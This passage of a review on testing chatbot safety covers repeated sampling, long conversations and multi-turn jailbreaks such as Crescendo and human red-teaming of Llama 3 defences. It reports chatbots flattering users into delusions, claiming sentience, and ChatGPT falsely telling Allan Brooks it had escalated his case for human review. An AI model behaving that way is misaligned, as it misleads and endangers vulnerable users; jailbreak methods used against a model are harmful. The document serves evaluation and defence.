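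Their explanation depends on the safest requests in the set. If some requests have harm probabilities as close to zero as one likes, there are always a few that survive, and the unbroken share falls as N^(−ν), where ν plays the same part as SABER's α. But if the attack raises even the safest request to some minimum harm probability m, every request has at least that chance of failing on each attempt. The unbroken share then falls as

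(1 − m)^N × N^(−ν)

up to a constant. With ν = 0.3 and that constant set to 1, about one request in eight would survive 1,000 attempts if there were no minimum. With a minimum of 1%, only about five in a million would survive. A judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of replies has the same effect as such a minimum, so an exponential fall in the measured share could come partly from grading errors.

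Biroli disputes both the fixed power and the meaning of the exponential fall. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one. After enough attempts to break nearly all the others, the measured unbroken share depends on that request alone, and any single request's chance of surviving falls exponentially. In random subsets drawn from 400 harmful requests, the change to exponential decline came later as the subset grew, as this explanation predicts. This suggests that the limited dataset caused the change in Biroli's own experiments, but it does not rule out a real minimum in Halder and colleagues' attacks.

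Before that change, Biroli found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. Biroli's alternative model, fitted on up to 100 attempts, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. These attacks added random noise to the attacked model's internal representation of the request rather than simply repeating the request, but the structure of Biroli's model also held for random changes to the letters.

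If the exponent rises with N, a prediction that holds it fixed will overestimate how many requests stay unbroken and make the chatbot look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues' results are mostly consistent with this, since SABER's prediction of ASR@1,000 was too low in nine of the 12 combinations. The errors were mostly small over a tenfold extension, but a tester who extends the curve a hundredfold or more should treat the result as a rough estimate.

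### Asking again or finding a better prompt

An attacker can also improve the prompt. Many automated attacks revise a prompt over hundreds of steps, then check the result with a single greedy reply. Beyer and colleagues asked how an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between revising the prompt and sampling more replies. They ran five attack methods on four open models with 100 harmful requests.

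One revision step took 35 to 392 times as much computation as sampling one extra 256-token reply, depending on the method. The best way to match the original attacks was to draw 100 to 200 replies and use far fewer revision steps, which could reduce total computation by a factor of up to 100. With the same amount of computation, adding samples raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It made little difference whether the attacker drew the samples at the end or spread them over the revision steps.

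Most of the revision methods added little. Beyer and colleagues measured the success rate of the prompt from each step separately and found that only GCG consistently produced better prompts, though PAIR did so to a lesser extent. Part of the apparent benefit of rewriting prompts therefore came from repeated sampling. Even GCG mainly reduced refusals and did not make the compliant replies more harmful.

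The number of samples also changed which model looked safer under GCG:

| Model | ASR with 1 sample | ASR with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, an added defence | 3% | 12% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one sample per request, but less safe with 50. The Circuit Breakers defence was still the most robust, so repeated sampling does not make all models equally easy to break. The team also designed an attack that makes the first token of the reply less predictable. Against Gemma, it succeeded for 6% of requests with one sample and 79% with 50, so a red team that took one reply per prompt would probably have discarded the attack.

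### When repeated sampling matters

A person who asks once faces a harm probability of p, which is a small risk if p is 1 in 10,000. Repetition matters when one person keeps asking or when very many people ask once.

A persistent attacker wants an answer to a particular request and needs only one success. Unlike an average over requests, ASR@N directly measures the probability of at least one success in N attempts. However, at a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, the attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average, which gives the provider a chance to notice and close the account. The attacker must also pick out the useful reply from thousands of refusals and wrong answers, which is hard for someone who doesn't already know the answer.

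When a chatbot has many users, harmful replies can appear even if no single user asks repeatedly. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful reply. The provider should expect an average of one harmful reply a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days will have none and others several. This calculation needs only the average probability of harm, weighted by how often users send each request. Feng and colleagues likewise show that the simple formula works with an average when each attempt uses a different, randomly chosen request.

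Most messages to a chatbot are not harmful requests. If one in 1,000 is, a million messages contain about 1,000 harmful requests, and the test results for harmful requests apply only to those. Feng and colleagues treat the remaining messages as risk-free. That is reasonable when the danger is that a chatbot will provide weapon instructions, but less reasonable when it might encourage a distressed person who never asked for anything forbidden.

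These calculations also assume that each attempt starts a new conversation. If a user asks again in the same conversation, the harm probability can rise or fall from one turn to the next.

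## Can a long conversation become harmful when each message looks acceptable?

A long conversation can become harmful this way even if nobody intends harm. A reply that is harmless on its own can be dangerous because of something the user wrote an hour earlier, and a long run of agreeable replies can strengthen a belief that any one of them would barely affect. To test for this, testers have to sample whole conversations.

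### A conversation as a chain of draws

Let uₜ be the user's message at turn t, aₜ the chatbot's reply, and hₜ₋₁ everything that both have written before turn t. Let q stand for the probabilities of the user's messages and π for the probabilities of the chatbot's replies. The probability of a complete trajectory of T turns is

P(u₁, a₁, …, u_T, a_T) = ∏ₜ q(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) × π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

where the vertical bar means "given" and the product runs from t = 1 to T. Written out for two turns, this is

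q(u₁) × π(a₁ | u₁) × q(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂)

The chatbot samples its first reply, a₁, from the second factor, π(a₁ | u₁), and a₁ then becomes part of the context for both the user and the chatbot. A single-turn benchmark measures this factor for the opening messages u₁ on its list, but none of the later factors.

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety training, proves that two models can score identically on a fixed set of training examples even though, over a conversation of T turns, one never gives an unsafe reply and the other gives one at every turn. This is possible because the examples don't include the conversation histories that arise in later turns, so the score doesn't constrain how a model responds to them.

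An invented example shows how the history can change a chatbot's behaviour. A user has a mistaken theory. The chatbot endorses it with probability 0.1 if its previous reply did not, and with probability 0.9 if its previous reply did. If eₜ is the probability of an endorsement at turn t, then

eₜ₊₁ = 0.9 eₜ + 0.1 (1 − eₜ) = 0.1 + 0.8 eₜ

The probability rises from 10% at the first turn to 18% at turn 2, 34% at turn 5 and 45% at turn 10, then levels off at 50%. The model is the same throughout, but a test of only opening messages would measure 10%.

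### One bad reply, harmless parts and gradual drift

Sometimes a long conversation becomes harmful in a single reply, for example when a chatbot gives dangerous instructions at turn 40. A judge who read only that reply would flag it, so the tester's main difficulty is reaching turn 40.

Harm can also come from combining details that are harmless separately. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article by a psychosis researcher in *JMIR Mental Health*, describes a test in which a user mentions losing a job and asks about tall bridges. GPT-5, instructed to act as a therapist, listed bridges. The job loss and the question were in the same message, but in a real conversation hundreds of messages could separate them.

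A warning sign and the innocent-looking request that follows it may even be in different conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use when a later request seems innocent. The company says its updates improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

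In gradual drift, the chatbot agrees a little more readily each time and both sides begin to treat guesses as established facts, without any particular reply or combination of replies being decisive. Liu, Zheng and colleagues looked for this in 27 simulated conversations of 12 turns in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Nine invented users each talked to a chatbot under three conditions: repeated prompts to keep to the facts, a one-time safety instruction, and no intervention. AI models scored how far the chatbot confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Repeated prompts lowered the mean score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, but the team could not distinguish the effect of these prompts from that of the one-time instruction, so the pilot does not show that the repetition helped.

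### Why the average per turn is not enough

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, averaged over 100-turn conversations. If every turn carries the same independent risk, the formula for repeated samples gives each conversation about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one harmful reply.

Now suppose that all the risk lies in 1% of conversations, perhaps those with a user in crisis. To produce the same average, 10% of the replies in those conversations must be harmful. Nearly all of those conversations will then contain a harmful reply, but the others will contain none, so only about 1% of all conversations will be affected. A third possibility is that the risk is zero for the first 90 turns and 1% at each of the last ten.

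| Where the risk lies | Average per turn | Conversations with a harmful reply by turn 20 | By turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally in every turn | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| in 1% of conversations | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| in the last ten turns | 0.1% | 0 | 9.6% |

If an average of 0.1% of replies are harmful, a 100-turn conversation will contain an average of 0.1 harmful replies, whether or not the turns are independent. The share of conversations affected can range from 0.1%, if every reply in those conversations is harmful, to 10%, if each has only one harmful reply. Li and colleagues define trajectory risk as the expected number of unsafe replies, which is the same in all three rows of the table. A tester therefore also has to count affected conversations and record when the first failure occurs.

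The formula for independent turns sometimes still gives a minimum failure rate when turns are not independent. Li and colleagues show that if the chance of failure is at least p at every turn until the first failure, at least 1 − (1 − p)^T of conversations will fail within T turns. Concentrated risk breaks this condition because each turn without a failure makes it more likely that the conversation is one of the safe ones. In the second row, only about one in 19,000 conversations with no failure after 50 turns belongs to the risky group.

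All these calculations count replies that a judge would flag. When a conversation drifts, or when harm is assembled from harmless parts, the conversation could end badly without any flagged replies, so the judge has to assess the whole conversation.

### What harmful conversations have looked like

In May 2025, Allan Brooks came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that the fate of the world was in his hands. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness, and he held this belief for around three weeks before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him out of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, which run to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the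 internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die.

Many of those messages would fail any reasonable test on their own, but others would probably pass. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it told him that it was escalating the conversation for OpenAI to review, and later that it had marked the case for human review. ChatGPT has no way to trigger such a review, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Because the replies look responsible, a judge would have to know what the product can do to recognise the harm.

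Adler also ran automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT on part of the transcripts. According to Futurism, they rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. The 85% figure comes from a sample of 200 messages, according to the news article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. One agreeable message is normal, so the concern is how many there were. To judge how abnormal 85% is, a tester would need the same measurement for conversations that did no harm.

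Brooks's case resembles others. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, using a model to label 28 kinds of behaviour. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The logs are not enough to determine whether these messages kept people talking or whether people who talked for longer were more likely to receive them.

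These case reports also cannot show how often such spirals happen. Many participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in the press, and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many comparable users came to no harm, which case reports do not show.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a person first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

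Developers seem able to reduce the decline. Morrin describes a 40-turn evaluation that OpenAI published in October 2025, in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version remained more stable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI says the updated model is over 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations.

### Replaying real conversations

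Long conversations differ from short ones in their users and subjects as well as their length. Researchers can separate the effect of length by giving a model the same user message with more or less of the preceding conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm.

Their main test uses 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages. At each user message, the tested model receives the original transcript up to that point and writes one reply. A judge model scores the reply, and the researchers then discard it, so the transcript for the next test keeps the original chatbot's reply. In the trajectory formula, each test is a single draw from π given a real history.

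When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The model might have been imitating bad replies in the longer history, so the researchers also adjusted for how often earlier replies showed the same behaviour. After that adjustment, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Length by itself therefore seems to weaken some safeguards, though its effects on sycophancy and on actively facilitating harm were not distinguishable from zero.

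The replay also shows how much a fresh sample can differ. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, 86.2% of which showed delusional behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure fell to 50.3%. They had expected a drop because they chose the excerpts for their harmful replies, and a new sample would often be less harmful. The original product may also have had instructions or stored memories that the replay lacked. For GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, the figure was 15.6%.

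Replay breaks the link between the chatbot's reply and the user's next message. If GPT-5.4 had disagreed at the third turn, the user might have dropped the idea, and the rest of the history would never have existed. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers from a bad history, not how likely it is to create one. The judge is also imperfect, with labels that matched human ones 77.9% of the time.

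### Letting the conversation run

A tester has to let a chatbot's replies influence what comes next to find out whether it creates a bad history. This usually requires a user simulator, a model that plays the user. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 such conversations of 20 turns each in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study led from Princeton University. They tried 14 opening messages about conspiracies, apparent mania and speculative theories on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, using each model through the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API, the connection that programmers use.

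The open model Kimi K2 played a trusting "seeker". For the website tests, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants and a GPT-5 judge graded each reply for four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, and four positive ones, such as referring the user to outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are the human graders' average totals per turn.

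| Version tested | Negative behaviours | Positive behaviours | Referrals to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API, so testers cannot apply a standard correction to API results. OpenAI describes these API versions as matching the models in ChatGPT, but the website may add its own instructions and filters or switch between models. Almost all automated testing uses an API, but the people in the reported cases mostly used the finished product.

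On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had nearly the same average for referrals to help, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, even as the simulated user became more absorbed, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help during the first five turns of a conversation but began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7. A five-turn test would have recorded the recommendations and missed the escalation.

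These curves come from 14 conversations per version, so their exact shape is uncertain. The two human graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 for harmful advice but 0.68 for referrals to help, so the finding about timing is one of the better supported results.

The test date also mattered. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with those the creator of the original benchmark got in August from the same 14 openings. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in the test set-up is less likely to have caused GPT-5's change.

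The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The factor of ten comes from the GPT-5 judge, while the human graders' October scores show only about 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative. There are no human grades for August. According to OpenAI's documentation, this API name points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so a result for "GPT-5" under that name applies to the version in use on the day of the test.

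### How realistic are simulated users?

A simulator replaces the real q in the trajectory formula with an invented one, and small errors multiply across turns. If a real user would be 90% as likely as the simulator to write each user message in a particular 20-turn conversation, real users would produce that conversation only 12% as often (0.9²⁰).

The Princeton team told Kimi K2, which played the user, never to end the conversation and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking. Real people close the app, go to sleep or ask a friend. In one conversation, the simulated user accepted advice to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while still typing. GPT-5 went along with this. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the simulator against real conversations, and that many people have far more than 20 turns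 in one session. Their results show how the chatbots treat a very suggestible user, but not how often such users talk to ChatGPT.

The Elevate benchmark, which the Christchurch Call Foundation presented in November 2026, tries to make the simulated users more credible. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks. The benchmark tested whether 11 chatbots push people towards violent extremism. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that their team based the opening messages on research into real extremist activity. A panel then checked the messages, and its members included people who work with those leaving violent movements. A simulated user continues the conversation, and judges score the whole conversation, with human experts as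 the reference.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Rice about the design. In some scenarios, a user looks for information, and the test is whether the chatbot notices when it should hold back. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it. A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges give it a failing grade. Rice says the team did not require unanimity because people disagree about where the risk begins when someone is angry but not planning anything. Under this rule, a conversation passes even if a minority of judges consider it dangerous. Expert checks improve the starting point, but they can't guarantee that the simulator's later messages resemble what an angry person would write after ten sympathetic replies.

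### From transcripts to people

Even a perfectly realistic transcript would record only words. Morrin argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from text, because two people can write similar things while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A user may also lose sleep, withdraw from friends or use the chatbot compulsively even if it never writes anything a judge would call unsafe.

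A chatbot could also err by refusing too abruptly. Many tests would count such a refusal as a success, but Morrin points to research on psychotherapy and crisis lines in which sudden endings were associated with worse outcomes. That research does not show that chatbot refusals hurt people, but it gives testers reason not to assume they are harmless. The article recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. It also proposes linking patients' donated transcripts to their health records so that researchers can calculate rates.

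One large experiment did measure effects on people, though on their political opinions and not their health. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

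Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single conversation that used open persuasion. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing. These results are evidence against the assumption that any slight bias in a chatbot will add up to a large change in its users.

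The main reason was lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the average participant had only two or three in eight weeks. On the team's combined scale of opinion, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If it came entirely from the 60% who were exposed, it would be about 0.057 for them, still far below the 0.36 from one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which assign people to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, where users decide what to talk about. Simulators that start every conversation on a dangerous subject may overstate it for the same reason.

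The result is weaker evidence about cases like Brooks's, because the covert chatbot argued against people's views and was allowed to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session, whereas ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in most of the messages that Adler sampled. An average can also hide severe effects on a few people. About 1,150 members of the covert group completed the final survey. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a group of that size would have only about an 11% chance of including anyone who was harmed.

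## What does adversarial testing over many turns find that single prompts miss?

An attacker who is refused can reword the request, add a reason or approach the subject differently, using the chatbot's replies to choose the next message. Single-prompt tests leave this out. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues measured what people could achieve with these tactics. The study came from Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers.

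The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Up to three experienced red-teamers attempted each of 240 harmful goals from HarmBench, working independently for at most 30 minutes each. A human reviewer and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes. For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of them worked.

| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
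|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The red-teamers also broke a fourth defence, Cygnet, for 70.4% of goals, although its developers had reported 0% in their own automated tests. The team published 537 successful conversations with 2,912 user messages, and other researchers have since reused them.

These gaps are far too large to be chance, but they don't isolate the effect of conversation. Besides several turns, the red-teamers had up to 90 minutes in total, a choice of three temperatures and human ingenuity. Li, Han and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two columns.

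### How the test works

Most later studies replace the human attacker with a model. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, describe a common structure for such tests:

1. The attacker receives a harmful goal and writes a message, usually with the conversation so far in view.
2. The target, the chatbot under test, replies.
3. A judge scores the reply against the goal.
4. A control rule decides whether to continue, reword the last message, return to an earlier turn, start a new conversation or stop.

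The loop ends when the judge reports success or the attacker reaches a limit. Turns and retries usually have separate limits, so ten turns with up to three retries each allow as many as 40 replies from the target, even if the published result counts them as one attack.

The attacker may also use the judge's scores to choose which messages to pursue. If the same judge decides the final result, the attacker may find replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful instead of replies that really are harmful.

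The simplest attacker follows a fixed script. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 scripts of two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Scripts take few resources to run, and every model receives the same messages. But, as with replayed transcripts, the next message doesn't depend on the target's reply. Song and colleagues also kept the scripts that had worked well against a group of test models, so high success rates partly reflect this selection.

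An adaptive attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. An attacker using tree search also tries several continuations from the same point and pursues the promising ones. With three options at each of five turns, a full search would cover 243 complete conversations and require 363 replies (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). Practical attacks explore only part of such a tree. Some of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested do this by backtracking or restarting with a new strategy.

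### Four turns of medical questions

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) compared scripted and adaptive attackers on the same requests. Each conversation began with one of 466 questions that a patient might ask a chatbot, such as whether a risky home treatment is safe, followed by three messages that pressed for an answer. One attacker used a fixed script, a second kept the script's order of tactics but adapted the wording to the replies, and a third chose its tactics freely. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

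| Target and attacker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed script | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, adapted wording | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, free choice of tactics | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, free choice of tactics | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Adapting only the wording made almost no difference by turn 4, but choosing the tactics freely added 19 percentage points. Most of the increase came at turn 2, so a two-turn test would have found much of the problem.

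The two models would have looked about equally safe in a single-turn test, since they were statistically indistinguishable at turn 1, but they were 19-fold apart by turn 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have treated persistence as a warning sign. It explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its replies at turn 1 and 38.8% at turn 4.

The size of the gap depends on how the tester counts failures. These rates are for each turn separately, not the share of conversations with an unsafe reply by that turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies to 31.8% of the questions at turn 1, and the user still has that advice even if the model refuses later. If one unsafe reply makes a conversation a failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate is at least 31.8%. GPT-4.1-mini's can't exceed 100%, so the gap would be at most about threefold.

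The judge received only the latest message and reply, so it could miss harm that depended on earlier turns. GPT-4o-mini was both the attacker and the judge in these runs, which may have biased the scores. Neither target had the extra instructions that a medical product would normally include.

Sheoran and Hao also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker. It refused to write 7.9% of the messages at turn 2 and 53.9% at turn 4, and the software passed these refusals to the target as if a user had written them. Red teams that use safety-trained models as attackers therefore need to detect refusals, or they may conclude that a target is robust when the attacker had actually refused to write the attacks.

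Single-turn tests can also overstate the accuracy of safety filters. A classifier that sorted messages by type of risk was right 95.5% of the time at turn 1 but only 48.5% at turn 4. It mostly mistook one type of risk for another but still detected danger, so adding its warnings to the messages reduced unsafe replies at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%. However, it flagged 45% of harmless questions in a separate test, too many for a medical product.

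### Fifteen commercial models

Cisco tested a wider range of models in its May 2026 report. It sent 30,090 single prompts to 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers believe models need outside protection.

The table gives some of the results with approximate 95% intervals. The multi-turn intervals are based on Cisco's formula and an equal share of the attacks for each model, about 466.

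| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% ± 0.6 | 11.2% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% ± 0.7 | 24.7% ± 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% ± 1.7 | 73.4% ± 4.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% ± 1.9 | 43.5% ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% ± 2.1 | 88.3% ± 2.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% ± 2.1 | 7.9% ± 2.4 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% ± 2.1 | 28.9% ± 4.1 |

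The multi-turn intervals are probably too narrow, because attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. Each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If these always succeeded or failed together, each model would have only about 97 independent results, and the intervals would be roughly twice as wide.

Some changes in the ranking are still clear. GPT-5.4 did far better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but far worse in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is within the margin of error. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved its multi-turn rate.

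Attack success rates for the Nova models probably fell because the two tests differed in more than length. An attacker with several turns can always begin with the single prompt, so extra turns can't reduce the chance of at least one success on the same request. Each model received 2,006 single prompts but took part in only about 97 conversations, so the requests can't have matched one for one. Cisco also selected many prompts because they had worked before, and it counted successes per attack, not per conversation. The report is good evidence that a single-prompt score can't substitute for a multi-turn score, but weaker evidence that conversation itself caused the differences.

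### Is it the conversation or the extra attempts?

Comparing a five-turn attack with a single attempt can't show how much the conversation adds, because five turns also give the target five chances to fail. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded for 86% of requests within five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn, and attributes the improvement to gradual steering. But if every request had a 35% chance of success on each attempt, five separate attempts would succeed for 88% of requests (1 − 0.65⁵). The true figure for separate attempts would be lower because some requests are harder than others.

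Some attacks labelled "multi-turn" barely use the later turns. For *PsychJail* (2026), the median success came at turn 1 against all four targets, partly because the attacker's training rewarded early success. A high score for such an attack is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves in long conversations.

Sheoran and Hao's results are harder to explain by extra attempts alone. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate per turn more than doubled. If each turn were only another try with the same chance of success, that rate would have stayed near 35% while the cumulative total rose. About half of the free attacker's messages at turn 2 just restated the request, which suggests that clever wording was not always necessary. To separate the effect of the conversation history from the effect of the new message, a tester would also have to send the later messages in fresh conversations.

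### Equal limits and stricter judges

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the number of attempts and the choice of judge affect published results. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then allowed at most ten exchanges, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

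| Attack | Original settings | At most 10 exchanges | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack fell from first place to third, and Foot-in-the-Door from second to last. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell only slightly when the team limited its attempts, so most of its apparent success came from a lenient judge. Requiring three judges to agree probably also rejects some real successes, so the figures in the last column may be too low. XTeaming and Crescendo differ by only about 11 of the 159 requests, too few to be confident about their order.

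Zhang and colleagues then started from Crescendo, which moves gradually from harmless questions towards the goal, and replaced one component at a time. How messages were written mattered most, while the rules for rewording and restarting had moderate effects. Crescendo and XTeaming, which base each message on the previous reply, were the top two attacks on all four targets under the combined restrictions. The other three attacks use messages planned in advance. Adapting to replies therefore seems to help even when the number of attempts is limited.

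Random variation between runs also helped attacks succeed. Repeating Crescendo's single strategy eventually worked about as often as using a different planned strategy for each run. This resembles the earlier finding that repeated sampling accounts for much of the apparent benefit of rewriting prompts.

The main comparison includes no single-turn attacks. An attacker can learn from a refusal and then try a better prompt in a new conversation, where the target has no record of the failed attempts. So if attackers do better when they can read replies, that alone does not show that the target becomes easier to break as a conversation continues.

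### Conversations condensed into one prompt

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a multi-turn attack needs the target model's replies. From each of the 537 conversations that Scale had published, they put only the user's messages into a single prompt. They tried three fixed layouts and compared each with the original conversation on four models.

| Model | Original conversation | Three single-prompt layouts | Best of the three layouts |
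|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

In the last column, which the study emphasises, the single prompt scored higher than the conversation on every model, but it had three attempts and the conversation had one. With one attempt each, the single prompt scored higher in six of the 12 comparisons and lower in six. All three single-prompt layouts scored lower than the conversation on Llama 3 70B and higher on Mistral 7B.

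The scoring may also have favoured the single prompts. In the conversations, the judge graded only the last reply, while the reply to a condensed prompt covered all the messages at once. The red-teamers had also chosen their messages in response to other models, so some may not have suited these four models' replies.

Even so, the condensed prompts often worked without any back-and-forth. The conversation may therefore have mattered most as a way to discover an effective series of messages, which anyone could then send as a single prompt. A single-turn benchmark could include such prompts, but its developers would first need multi-turn testing to find them.

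### One attack type in a payment test

Research on multi-turn attacks often tests models older than those in use. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (October 2026), a study of attackers that learn from refusals, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all from 2024. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports results for much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but the test used an AI agent that makes payments rather than an ordinary chatbot.

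The attacks came from a public contest in which people tried to persuade an agent to send money to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models in a simulated bank, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the full series of messages. A failure meant money went to a recipient the policy did not allow, so the count did not depend on a judge's opinion. Uchibeke's company makes a payment check that the study also evaluates, but the figures here come from runs without it.

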